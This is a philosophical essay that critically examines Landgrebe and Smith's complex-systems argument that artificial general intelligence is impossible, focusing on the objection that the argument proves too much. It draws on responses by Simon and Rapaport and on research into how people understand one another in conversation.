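# The objection that complex-systems arguments against machine intelligence prove too much

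## What do the argument and the objection say?

Defenders of complex-systems arguments against machine intelligence start from the difference between systems we can predict and systems we can't. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can predict the weather a month ahead, next year's share prices, or the course of a dinner-table conversation. The defenders hold that the human brain is like the weather in this respect, and they conclude that nobody will ever write down the mathematics a computer would need to match it. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give the fullest version in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe founded a German AI company and has a background in mathematics and neuroscience. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who works on ontology, the classification of the kinds of things there are.

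One reply, called the proves-too-much objection, is that such an argument would rule out more than machine intelligence. Brains also deal with complex systems, most obviously other people, without predicting them in any detail. If the lack of a full model of these systems were enough to rule out intelligence, people and crows wouldn't be intelligent either.

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) based an earlier version of the argument on human dialogue alone. They argued that a generally intelligent machine would have to hold a conversation, and that conversation cannot be modelled mathematically. Their book, which extends the case to the brain and to complex systems in general, appeared in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, as Janna Hastings (2024) notes in *In Our Own Image*. Her essay introduces a symposium on the book in the journal *Cosmos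 + Taxis*, which closes with a reply from Landgrebe and Smith. A second edition of the book followed in 2025. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, published in October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the thesis against critics who appeal to the computability of physics or to rising benchmark scores.

### The argument, step by step

Landgrebe and Smith use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. Their foreword sets out the argument in seven steps, paraphrased below.

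- A1. To build an AGI, engineers would need a technology at least as intelligent as a human being. (This follows from the definition.)
- A2. The only way to engineer such a technology is to write a software emulation of the human brain and nervous system. To emulate a system is to reproduce its behaviour by means of another system.
- B1. To write a software emulation of a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
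- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- B3. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
- B4. So nobody can write a software emulation of them.
- C. So an AGI is impossible.

The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject A2, B1, B2 or B3. A2 is a bold claim because it excludes any machine that reaches human-level competence by a non-human route; the authors say that they consider and reject such routes elsewhere in the book. B2 is the impossibility premise, and most of the book's mathematics is meant to support it. The authors also say that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive performance of a crow, so the argument involves animals from the start.

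They compare C to the thesis that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. Someone might hope that future mathematics will make the brain tractable, just as someone might hope that future physics will permit perpetual motion. They answer that making the brain tractable would require discoveries more far-reaching than Newton's and Leibniz's invention of the calculus, and that nobody is even close to proposing any.

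Landgrebe and Smith distinguish the technically impossible (beyond today's technology), the physically impossible (contrary to the laws of physics) and the mathematically impossible, where a precisely stated problem has no solution for reasons of mathematics alone. When they call machine intelligence impossible, they mainly mean mathematically impossible. One of their examples of this kind of impossibility is the halting problem, which is that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

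That example sets a very high bar, because Turing's proof about halting covers every possible algorithm. The case for B2 is largely a survey, as the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) describes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. It goes through the known kinds of mathematical model one at a time and explains why each fails on complex systems. Even a thorough survey of known methods is not a proof about unknown ones, and William Rapaport (2024) objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the argument shows impossibility only for current techniques. Perpetual motion is also a physical impossibility under the argument's own classification, so the comparison conveys confidence in B2 more than it describes what has been proved.

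Landgrebe and Smith make the claim more exact in the 2026 paper. They hold that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting state needed to calculate a brain's behaviour, not that a computer would be unable to do the calculation if it had them. A full physical simulation would need the initial quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

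### Complex systems, logic systems and models

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, not as a synonym for "complicated". They list seven properties and call a system complex if it has any one of them. The explanations in the table follow Simon's summary of the book, but most of the examples are more everyday than the book's.

| Property | What it means | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
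| Evolutionary character | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part appear | A high street where shops close and new trades move in |
| Element-dependent interactions | How parts affect one another depends on what kind of part each is, and roles can change | A family dinner, where every pair of relatives has its own way of talking |
| Force overlay | Several physical forces act at once and their effects mix | A leaf falling in a gusty wind |
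| Non-ergodicity | The average along one history differs from the average over all possible histories, or never settles | A gambler's savings |
| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling into equilibrium | Soup on a lit stove |
| Context-dependence | The boundary with the surroundings, and the states open to the system, keep shifting | The right length for a pause in a conversation |
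| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start grow into large ones | The weather a month from now |

*Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024), a sympathetic contribution to the symposium, repeats the book's example of a pause in conversation. How long the pause should last depends on whether the occasion is a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on the other person's social standing, and on whether that person has just glanced at a phone.

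Non-ergodicity is the least familiar item, and Landgrebe and Smith now treat it as the formal core of their case. They borrow an example from Ole Peters, who writes on ergodicity in economics. A gambler stakes everything on each round, which multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over all outcomes, wealth grows by 5% a round, because $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1.5+\frac{1}{2}\cdot 0.6=1.05$. But a gambler who wins once and loses once turns 100 into 150 and then into 90. Over a long run, the typical growth factor is $\sqrt{1.5\cdot 0.6}\approx 0.949$, a loss of about 5% a round. Almost everyone who keeps playing eventually loses nearly all their money, even though the average across all players rises.

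A machine-learning program trained on past data can be trusted on new data only if both come from the same distribution, and the authors argue that a non-ergodic process does not guarantee this. But the gamble they use as an example is non-ergodic, and two lines of arithmetic model it completely, so non-ergodicity alone cannot put a process beyond mathematics. They say themselves that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Presumably the difficulty arises when several of the seven properties occur together. Simon restricts his discussion to systems that have all seven, as he believes biological systems in general do.

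A logic system has none of the seven properties. The book, as quoted by Simon, describes it as a simple device built so that one can predict its behaviour with "the equations of physics and the rules of logic". Landgrebe and Smith count all machines as logic systems, including computers running any program. Nature contains a few near cases, such as the solar system considered as bodies under gravity, which Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Ontologies of common sense, physics and mathematics* comes very close. Simon finds the boundary unclear, because the book's stricter definition seems to include three bodies orbiting one another, a textbook source of chaos. He suggests reading "logic system" as "system not too complex to model well enough". This reading is charitable, but if logic systems are by definition the ones people can model, and complex systems are all the rest, then B2 is true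 by definition. It then doesn't establish whether the brain is a complex system, so the seven properties have to establish that independently.

In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say that the class of complex systems includes all organisms and all of inanimate nature. This breadth helps the critic, because every success in dealing with any part of nature then becomes a possible counterexample.

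B2 rules out models that are "synoptic and adequate". On the definitions that Simon quotes from the book, a model is synoptic if one can use it to engineer a system or emulate its behaviour. It is adequate, relative to a list of requirements, if the resulting artefact or emulation meets all of them. An adequate model may therefore be a rough approximation, provided that its errors don't stop the requirements from being met. The impossibility premise claims that even good-enough models of complex systems cannot be built, which is stronger than the truism that no model is perfect. How strong this claim is depends on the requirements. For AGI, the requirement is to cope with the world about as well as people do.

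### What it is to prove too much

Anselm of Canterbury argued in the eleventh century that God must exist. He defined God as a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. If such a being existed only in the mind, one could conceive of something greater, the same being existing in reality too, which contradicts the definition. So, he concluded, the being exists in reality.

Gaunilo, a monk of the same period, applied Anselm's argument to an island instead of God. He imagined an island more excellent than every other land. If it existed only in the mind, any real island would surpass it, so it must be real. Nobody should believe in an island on these grounds, and Gaunilo concluded that nobody should accept Anselm's reasoning either.

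The critic applies the argument's reasoning to a different subject and reaches a plainly false conclusion. Gaunilo derived the existence of something no one has reason to believe in, while the critic of Landgrebe and Smith derives the non-existence of something everyone can observe. In both cases, if the new argument really is parallel to the original, some premise or step in the original is faulty.

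Gaunilo did not have to identify the mistake in Anselm's argument, and he could not have identified it from the form of his reply alone. Philosophers have disagreed about it ever since. Kant blamed the idea that existence is a property a thing can have or lack. The standard way to resist such an objection is to deny the parallel, as Anselm did. He answered that his reasoning applies only to that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and that an island is no such thing. Even if the objection succeeds, a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Gaunilo was a monk and did not doubt that God exists. Similarly, a critic who shows that the complex-systems argument proves too much has not shown that anyone can build an AGI.

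### The objection in numbered form

No single paper sets out the whole objection to Landgrebe and Smith, so the version below is a reconstruction. Simon supplies most of the material, in a reconstruction of his own that he calls the Coping Argument, and Rapaport adds that perfect theories may be unnecessary. The version below combines their points and extends them to three test cases. In it, "coping" means dealing with the situations one meets well enough to get by, whether or not one can predict them.

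1. Nobody can have an adequate and synoptic model of a complex system. (This is the impossibility premise.)
2. A machine could cope with a complex system only by having such a model of it. (Call this the modelling requirement.)
3. What holds for machines in step 2 holds for everything else: without the model, no coping.
4. Other people are complex systems. So are the changing surroundings in which animals live, and so is much of what applied scientists work on, from living bodies to the weather.
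5. So people cannot cope with one another, animals cannot learn to cope with their surroundings, and applied scientists cannot cope with their subject matter.
6. But all of them do.
7. So at least one of steps 1 to 4 is false.

The three cases bear on different steps. Two strangers who reach a doorway together work out who goes first, though neither has a mathematical model of the other. Landgrebe and Smith point out that predicting a foraging parrot's behaviour would take a mathematical model, but only the scientist watching needs one, and the parrot finds its food without any mathematics. Both cases count against steps 2 and 3, but not against the impossibility premise.

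Applied science is different, because engineers and doctors do use models. Landgrebe and Smith write that the models of physics are "all in a strict sense wrong", but in the same passage credit physics with reliable cars, planes and MRI scanners. If a partial model of a complex system is good enough for some purpose, it is adequate for that purpose by the book's definition. In applied science, the objection therefore challenges step 1, or at least how widely it can be applied.

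Simon does use the words "proves too much", but about a narrower claim. In one passage of the book, the authors argue that a program running on a computer, which is a logic system, can only be a model of a logic system. Simon answers with cellular automata such as the Game of Life, programs that have very simple rules but whose results can be discovered only by running them. This dispute is about what a computer can represent, and the numbered objection does not depend on it.

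Defenders can reply in three main ways. They can deny that the argument assumes the modelling requirement, and the text gives them some support, since steps A1 to C mention a model of the brain but not of its surroundings. They can reject step 3 by exempting brains, as Landgrebe and Smith do when they write that the human brain responds adequately "without any preparation" to non-ergodic processes, which no one can model mathematically. Or they can say that only designed things need models, because an engineer must predict what a device will do before building it, whereas nobody designed the brain.

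## Does the argument assume that coping requires a complete model?

Suppose a company wants to build a robot waiter as good as a human one. Complexity could make the project fail in two ways. The engineers might try to copy a waiter's brain and fail because nobody can model a brain well enough. Or they might try to prepare the robot for the restaurant and fail because nobody can model the customers and the kitchen well enough. Rapaport separates these problems in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* by distinguishing two complex systems, the human being and the universe in which a human or a machine has to act.

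The proves-too-much objection is that waiters deal with customers without having mathematical models of them, so the lack of such models can't be what rules out a robot waiter. But a defender who claims only that nobody can copy a waiter's brain can accept this. Steps A1 to C are only about copying, as are the summary in Landgrebe and Smith's description of their book and the condensed version in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*. If the whole argument were about copying, the objection wouldn't apply to it.

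### Where the surroundings come in

Landgrebe and Smith's argument involves a machine's surroundings because they define AGI partly as the ability to cope with the human world. By itself, this definition only sets a standard of performance, as a driving test does, and a driver doesn't have to model the traffic to pass.

Other passages of the book go further, and Rapaport quotes several of them. Landgrebe and Smith write that for a machine meant to replace people at complex tasks in natural environments, "inexact predictions are insufficient". For self-driving cars they ask for "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which they say complex systems put out of reach. On language, they argue that a computer needs a mathematical model in order to compute anything and that no adequate model of conversation is possible. Programmers therefore have to use inadequate models,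 they say, and the resulting machine answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question. In these passages they attribute the machine's failure to the lack of an adequate model of the traffic or of the other speaker, so they are relying on the modelling requirement.

Landgrebe and Smith (2021) give the fullest version of the argument in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*. They take their standard of intelligence from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted machines that could move around in changing environments and sense their surroundings well enough to survive and reproduce. Insects meet this standard, but Landgrebe and Smith argue, in roughly the following steps, that no machine ever will.

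- A machine that acts in the open world has to deal with surroundings made up of complex systems.
- To build it, engineers must specify how it should interact with those surroundings, and this takes a mathematical model.
- Every such model has a fixed list of variables, but complex systems keep producing new kinds of thing and new kinds of interaction.
- A model fitted to data also needs representative samples, and a non-ergodic process doesn't supply them.
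- So nobody can build the machine.

They contrast missile defence with driving. An incoming missile obeys Newton's laws, and the same few variables describe it throughout its flight. A car in San Francisco may meet a confused pedestrian in dense fog, or a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball.

A human driver has probably never met the birds and the child together either, and has no list of variables that covers them, but still brakes. The example makes it plausible that nobody can model everything that might happen on a road, but it doesn't show that a driver needs to. The second step in the list is meant to close this gap, but I don't think anyone should accept it as it stands, because the rule "brake for anything large and unexpected" specifies an interaction without predicting what the large thing will be.

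In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith still base their argument on the environment. The central claim of their abstract is that nobody will achieve the models needed for cognitive behaviour in "open-ended, thermodynamically complex and non-ergodic environments". Later in the paper they imagine an exact simulation of one brain and object that it would reproduce a single history of a non-ergodic system, so it would not be a predictive model of an open environment. This is an odd objection if the argument is only about copying brains, because here the copying has succeeded. The original brain isn't a predictive model of its environment either. If it copes anyway, an exact simulation with similar senses and limbs should cope too. Landgrebe and Smith may only mean that the simulation would be useless as a forecasting tool, which is true, but their definition of AGI doesn't require a forecasting tool.

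So Landgrebe and Smith do use the modelling requirement, although they leave it out of the numbered argument. Whether they need it depends on how they defend A2, which rules out every route except emulating the brain. Engineers built planes without copying birds, so A2 isn't obvious. The modelling requirement would support it: whatever its design, the machine would need a model of its surroundings, and nobody can provide one. Without the requirement, A2 needs some other defence. (This link is a reconstruction. Landgrebe and Smith don't present the argument about surroundings as support for A2, and they dismiss at least one alternative route on other grounds. In the 2021 paper they say that nobody could evolve an intelligent machine artificially, because nobody understands evolutionary pressure well enough to imitate it.)

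### How well do people cope?

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon turns the argument about surroundings into a short deduction, the Coping Argument. He traces it to the 2021 paper but says that the exact formulation is his own. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. There are complex systems of which no adequate and synoptic computational model is possible.
2. People cope.
3. If human brains are computers, people cope if and only if they have adequate and synoptic computational models of some of these systems, namely those in their environmental niche.
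4. So human brains are not computers.

By "brains are computers", Simon means that computations in the brain explain human-level intelligence. The deduction is valid, because if brains were computers, premises 1 and 3 would together imply that people don't cope, which contradicts premise 2. The half of premise 3 that says anyone with such models would cope is unproblematic, since they presumably would if they could use the models quickly enough. The other half, that no one can cope without them, is the modelling requirement applied to brains.

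The conclusion is about brains, but the same reasoning works for machines. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, gives a version in which people cope with the complex systems around them, and AGI is possible only if a machine could do the same by modelling them adequately and synoptically.

Simon grants premise 1 for the sake of argument and asks what "cope" means. It might mean doing as well as one would with adequate and synoptic models of one's surroundings. Such models would give people predictions as accurate as they needed, and therefore astonishing control over nature. Nobody has that, so premise 2 is false if this is what coping means. People who can't know whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market, and people alienate their friends by accident. Simon also cites the psychologists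 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who studied the rules of thumb people rely on and the errors these produce.

If coping means what people actually manage, premise 2 is true but premise 3 loses its support, because computers can follow rules of thumb too. A very short program could, without any forecast, recommend packing for both kinds of weather. In his review, Simon makes the same point about hurricanes, since computer models are imperfect but arguably the best means people have of dealing with them. Either these models are enough for coping, and premise 3 sets the bar too high, or they aren't, and people don't cope with hurricanes.

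The dilemma does more to remove a reason against machine intelligence than to provide one for it. Simon himself says that premise 3 comes out false "or at least unsupported" in substance, and the weaker verdict is safer. He appeals to the Church-Turing thesis, that a simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and to a theorem that neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Neither shows that a computer can cope as humans do. Landgrebe and Smith rightly point out that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it, and that it applies to a fixed function over a bounded range of inputs. But they are claiming an impossibility, so the lack of support for premise 3 is a bigger problem for them than for Simon.

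He also sets bodily coping aside and discusses only intellectual coping. A defender could appeal to bodily coping instead, since carrying four plates through a crowded room is a large part of a waiter's job. But the defender would still have to argue that a machine can't carry the plates without modelling the crowd.

Simon doesn't pursue one complication. A model is adequate only relative to requirements, and AGI doesn't require anything like mastery of nature. If it only requires coping about as well as people do, premise 3 becomes almost trivial for a machine that works by computing over a model, because any such machine that copes that well has a model adequate for doing so. But premise 1 then means that no model can support human-level coping, which is the claim in dispute, and the failure of month-long weather forecasts is no evidence for it. Premise 1 is plausible only in a demanding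 sense of "adequate" and premise 3 only in a modest one, but the argument needs both to be plausible in the same sense.

Requiring a "synoptic" model is also a problem. Waiters have to serve customers, but it is hard to see why they would need a model that lets them engineer or emulate customers.

### What Landgrebe and Smith concede

In their reply to the symposium, Landgrebe and Smith deny that the book contains an argument like Simon's. They say they have several reasons for not making it, and the one they give is that humans, unlike other animals, have no environmental niche. Human intelligence, they say, can turn to any subject, at any place or time.

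This is a weak reason. The word "niche" in premise 3 only picks out the relevant systems, and replacing it with "surroundings" would require no other changes. Shortly before disowning the argument, they write that people always live among overlapping and constantly changing complex systems, and that humans have evolved to cope with them. And in 2021 they did argue that the complexity of the surroundings makes machine intelligence impossible. A better complaint would be that Simon's conclusion differs from theirs. The 2021 paper is about what engineers can build, and one could accept its conclusion without taking any view on whether brains compute.

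They then accept the dilemma. They agree that the argument has a flaw, but insist that the argument is Simon's and that repairing it is up to him. They suggest he could do so by giving up the idea that the human mind is some sort of computer. They also say that premises 1 and 3 are false, for the reasons given in their book.

It is surprising that they call premise 1 false, because it is a weaker form of their own impossibility premise. They hold that no complex system has an adequate and synoptic model, and premise 1 requires only that some don't. If premise 1 were false, every complex system, including the brain, would have such a model, and their case against AGI would fail. Elsewhere in the same reply they repeat that nobody can use mathematics to build a model of a complex system, and in 2026 they defend the thesis again. Calling premise 1 false is therefore almost certainly a slip,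 and a critic shouldn't rely on it. They had just summarised Simon's objections to premises 2 and 3 and may have meant to write those numbers, although they clearly believe that people cope in some sense.

Giving up premise 3 would be a real concession, but it isn't clear that they intend one. They may mean only that people cope without adequate and synoptic models. That is consistent with premise 3, which is about what would be true if brains were computers. Someone who thinks that brains aren't computers can accept both claims. To reject premise 3, one has to hold that a computing system could cope without such models.

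If Landgrebe and Smith hold this, they have given up the modelling requirement, which is step 2 of the numbered objection. The unpredictability of traffic and conversation would then be no obstacle in principle to a machine, and they would have to withdraw the demand for exact predictions. They would keep the argument about emulating the brain, but they would have to defend A2 without appealing to the complexity of the surroundings.

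Their suggested repair makes the milder reading more likely. On that reading, they concede nothing about machines and hold that a machine needs a model where a person doesn't. That position is coherent, but the road and the restaurant are equally unpredictable for people and machines, so unpredictability can't establish this difference between them.

### Must the predictions be exact?

Rapaport thinks that Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection. He asks whether people make exact predictions when they perform complex tasks in natural environments, and whether an AGI has to be better than people. Human drivers are complex systems who deal with other complex systems, and they have accidents. He proposes comparing the total number of serious accidents self-driving cars have with the number human drivers have, though he allows that the cars might have new kinds of accident. On conversation, he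 similarly points out that people under pressure also respond badly to emergencies, and that many people miss puns.

Rapaport also argues that leaving things out can be an advantage. He quotes the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who held that all models are partial and that an agent unable to ignore anything would be overwhelmed by detail and never act. Rapaport adds an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a hot-air balloonist has no use for the mechanics of each atom in the balloon and would only be distracted by so much information. Rapaport thinks the important question is how small the gap between a partial model and a full one must be before a machine can operate in the real world.

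Landgrebe and Smith answer that perfection plays no role in their argument, and they count 33 uses of the word in its various forms in Rapaport's essay. They claim that human mathematics cannot model any complex system, including the one that enables a foraging parrot to master a new situation without trial and error. They add that nobody knows how to emulate such a system "at any level of exactness".

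Landgrebe and Smith are right that the book's definition of "adequate" allows rough approximations, so Rapaport is wrong to say that it means "perfect" there. But they also wrote the sentences about inexact predictions and mathematical proof, which their reply doesn't explain. The parrot example is about emulating a brain, whereas Rapaport had asked about driving and conversation, where the issue is the surroundings.

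In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith grant that mathematics can model complex systems partially, approximately and for limited purposes, which is also hard to reconcile with "at any level of exactness". They even count large language models as computable partial models, which produce mostly correct syntax. Presumably they would say that no collection of partial models reproduces the behaviour of the whole system. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that each model is partial.

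They do argue directly against approximation, and Rapaport quotes their claim that the results of an approximate model deviate exponentially from reality. How much this matters depends on how far ahead one has to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver misjudges a cyclist's position by 1 cm and the error doubles every second. After ten seconds the error is $2^{10}=1024$ cm, more than ten metres, and the prediction is useless. But if the driver looks again every half-second and is never more than 1 cm out at each look, the error stays below $2^{0.5}\approx 1.4$ cm. It still grows exponentially between looks, but never for long enough to become large. Looking again won't help a driver who can't make sense of what is there, and the 2021 paper puts most weight on new kinds of thing, though these sometimes baffle people too.

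A more promising defence is that machines fail in a different way from people. Landgrebe and Smith accepted in 2021 that people regularly fail in conversation, but predicted that a trained program would fail in a way that reveals a complete inability to meet basic human expectations. The standard here is ordinary human competence, not perfection. Since the prediction is about performance, it should be checked by looking at how machines perform. Their evidence was that the chatbots of the time still couldn't smoothly book a room or a flight.

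An impossibility argument based on the complexity of a machine's surroundings needs a modelling requirement that a machine must meet to cope as well as humans do, but that no machine can meet. The table compares three candidates.

| What coping would require | Do people meet it? | Does the impossibility of AGI follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prediction of the surroundings | No. | No, unless someone shows that machines need it although people don't. |
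| A model good enough for the task | Yes, if habits and rules of thumb count as models. If they don't, people manage the task without one. | Only if no model can support human-level coping, which Landgrebe and Smith assert but have not proved. |
| A partial model | Yes. | No. Landgrebe and Smith accept that computers can run partial models of complex systems. |

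## How do people deal with one another without complete models?

A waiter notices a customer patting her pockets and looking under the table, guesses that she has lost her phone, and goes over to help. He has no equations for her brain, but he may have some cruder model of her. How crude it could be depends on how people understand one another, which psychologists and philosophers explain in three main ways.

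### Theory, simulation and interaction

According to the "theory theory", people understand each other by using an everyday theory of the mind, made up of rough generalisations such as that people look for a thing where they believe it is. On this account, the waiter infers what the customer wants and believes from what she does. Supporters often cite the false-belief test, in which a child watches a puppet put a marble in a basket and leave. A second puppet then moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks the child where the first puppet will look for it. Most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble really is, while most five-year-olds point to the basket, apparently because they have learned that people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are false.

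Under the theory theory, people have more of a model of one another than they do under its rivals, but that model is still very sparse. The model predicts that the puppet will go to the basket, but not how long she will search or what she will say when she finds it empty. Its variables are beliefs and desires, and nobody could use it to engineer or emulate a person, so it isn't synoptic in Landgrebe and Smith's sense.

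According to simulation theory, the waiter can use his own mind as a stand-in for hers, so he doesn't need generalisations about minds. He imagines patting his own pockets like that, concludes that he would be looking for a phone, and assumes the same of her. All he needs to know about her is how she differs from him. People often get these differences wrong, for example when they buy others presents they would like themselves.

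Simulation theory should appeal to a defender of Landgrebe and Smith. If it is right, people deal with one complex system by using another of the same kind, and a computer couldn't do this if all computers are logic systems. But simulation doesn't provide detailed predictions either. The waiter's brain has a different history from the customer's, and if brains are chaotic, the two will soon diverge. His own mind gives him a rough idea of what she wants, which is enough to help her. People also get along with dogs and horses, whose minds they can simulate only very roughly.

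The philosopher Shaun Gallagher and other supporters of interaction theory think both accounts make everyday social life sound too intellectual. They hold that the waiter normally just sees that the customer is looking for something. He walks over, she points under the next table, he bends down, and neither has to work out what the other is thinking. On this account, people mostly rely on practised ways of responding to faces, gestures and tones of voice, and need hardly any model.

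Each account may be right about some occasions. Someone might read a friend's face directly, imagine being in her place before giving her bad news, and theorise only about a stranger who does something odd. The proves-too-much objection doesn't depend on which account is right, because even the theory theory requires much less than a model that could emulate another person.

### How accurately do people read one another?

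In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many lie-detection experiments. Participants watched or listened to people and judged, without special equipment, whether they were lying or telling the truth. On average the participants did only slightly better than chance, and they were more inclined to believe people than to disbelieve them.

William Ickes, another psychologist, studied how well people can tell what someone else is thinking. In his best-known method, he and his colleagues film two people talking in a waiting room without telling them beforehand. Each person then watches the film alone, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. The partner watches the same film, with the same stops, and guesses what the other person wrote. Strangers get most of these guesses wrong. Close friends do better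 but still get most of them wrong.

More information doesn't necessarily make people's lives predictable. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose organisers published the results in 2020, teams of researchers received detailed data on several thousand American families, from a child's birth to age nine. They had to predict outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. The organisers scored the predictions against answers they had held back. Even the best entries were not very accurate, and only slightly better than a simple model with a handful of inputs. This result is about statistical models, not everyday social judgement, and it gives some support to Landgrebe and Smith's view that human affairs resist mathematical prediction. But the children's parents and teachers managed to deal with them throughout those years without accurate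 forecasts.

These tests are hard because liars try to mislead, private thoughts may leave no outward sign, and six years is a long time in a child's life. People can still predict some of each other's behaviour. A waiter can predict with near certainty that his customers will sit on the chairs, order from the menu and pay before they leave. He doesn't need to know anything about them individually, because they follow the same conventions as everyone else. So people's models of one another are useful mainly for predicting conventional behaviour, and much less so for working out what a particular person is thinking or will be doing in a few years.

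### Repairing misunderstandings

A speaker who isn't sure what the listener is thinking can often find out within seconds. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, compared recorded conversations in 12 languages from 8 families. In all of them they found the same system of other-initiated repair, in which the listener signals that something was unclear and the speaker fixes it. People use it often because communication often breaks down. The researchers argue that a communication system as complex as human language would have little adaptive value if its users couldn't detect and correct such problems.

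Listeners can signal trouble in more or less specific ways. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, a study of repair in Vietnamese, lists five that earlier researchers had identified in English. A listener can say "huh?" or "what?", ask "who?" or "where?", repeat part of what the speaker said, repeat part of it and add a question word, or offer an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

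In their 2019 paper on dialogue, Landgrebe and Smith discuss the sentence "They caught a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died." The grammar doesn't determine whether a fish or an angler died, and they say that a machine will usually lack the context it needs to decide. A person who comes in halfway through the story may lack that context too, but can ask "One of the fish?", and the speaker only has to say yes or no. The listener can ask this without a model of the speaker, just by noticing that the sentence has two readings and that the difference matters.

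Frequent correction makes inaccurate guesses much less harmful because errors don't have time to grow, as with the driver who keeps looking at the cyclist. Suppose a listener misunderstands one remark in ten, and the speakers repair four out of five of these mistakes. Then only two remarks in a hundred stay misunderstood, even though the listener's first guesses are no better than before.

Repair doesn't always work. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* describes three steps in a repair: the source of the trouble, the signal that something is wrong, and the completion. It reports that Reddit users often start repairs that nobody completes. One plausible explanation is that people can easily leave a forum conversation, whereas the waiter and the customer have to sort out the order. If so, some of the success of face-to-face conversation comes from the situation and not from what the speakers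 know about each other.

Landgrebe and Smith describe much of this themselves. In the 2019 paper they write that speakers get only a partial picture of how others take their remarks, and that some misunderstandings go unnoticed for a whole conversation. They cite a linguist who tried to spell out everything the question "Go anywhere today?" leaves unsaid, and whose version ran to 15 lines and was still incomplete. They take from the philosopher Hilary Putnam the point that people regularly use words they don't fully understand, as when two politicians argue about nuclear power on television and leave the details to experts. They also note that many people find it hard to talk to a stranger on the phone, because the two share no surroundings that would help them interpret each other.

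Landgrebe and Smith even count giving up as a way of coping. Someone who doesn't understand a word of what a foreigner says can use gestures or abandon the attempt, and they say that either response can fit that person's intentions. This very undemanding standard matches the modest sense of "cope" that Simon distinguishes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. A machine or a waiter that gave up whenever it was confused would be useless, so the relevant question is how often each has to give up.

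### More conversations than stars

Landgrebe and Smith also argue from the number of possible conversations. After very few exchanges, they say, the possible sequences of remarks and replies outnumber the stars in our galaxy, and after a few more they outnumber the stars in the universe. They conclude that nobody could ever collect enough material to train a machine to converse.

The arithmetic is correct. Suppose that a speaker has 1,000 possible replies at each turn. Two turns then allow $1000^2=10^6$ sequences. Four turns allow $1000^4=10^{12}$, or a trillion, which is more than the few hundred billion stars that astronomers usually estimate are in the galaxy. Eight turns allow $10^{24}$, which is about the upper end of common estimates for the number of stars in the observable universe.

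But children don't sample these sequences either. A child who heard a different four-turn conversation every second for ten years would hear about 315 million, or roughly one in 3,000 of the possible ones. Real children hear far fewer and still learn to talk, so learning to converse can't require a sample of most possible conversations.

If the number of possible cases ruled out a skill, it would also rule out things that machines plainly can do. There are nearly $10^{20}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a short program can multiply any of them correctly even though it has encountered at most a tiny fraction of them. The number of pairs doesn't matter because multiplication follows a rule.

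A defender should reply that conversation follows no such rule, which is closer to what Landgrebe and Smith rely on. In a passage from their book quoted in Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they write that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". This repeats their point about representative samples, and if it is right, it is a serious obstacle. But it doesn't depend on the number of possible conversations, since an unpredictable process with only ten possible outcomes would be just as hard to learn. Children do learn from these same conversations, so either the conversations are regular enough to learn from or children have some other resource.

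In the 2019 paper's example of the irregularity, Mary and Jack are talking, and in the seventh round Mary refers back to the third. Her remark reminds Jack of an experience she knows nothing about, and his answer makes sense to him but surprises her. Landgrebe and Smith infer that nobody can formalise the relation between a remark and the reply to it, since the reply may depend on things outside the conversation.

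This is a good example of why conversations are hard to predict, but Mary can't predict Jack's answer either, because she doesn't have his memories. She carries on by asking what he means or working it out from what he says next. A machine talking to Jack would be in the same position. To show that the machine must fail where Mary succeeds, Landgrebe and Smith need to identify something she has that the machine can't have.

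The same problem affects another of their arguments. They point out that nobody can observe how a listener interprets a remark, and conclude that interpretations can't serve as training data and a machine will never learn how one remark leads to the next. But children can't observe other people's interpretations either. They see what people say and do, and what happens afterwards. A defender could again appeal to what children bring to the conversation, which here would be interpretations of their own to start from, as simulation theory would suggest.

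### What do people have that a machine must lack?

Rapaport quotes at length the book's explanation of how people succeed in conversation. It says that people share linguistic abilities and a common stock of knowledge, and that language narrows down what a speaker could mean, leaving the listener fewer possibilities to search through. It adds that speakers actively form and interpret remarks in the light of their "own intentions of the moment".

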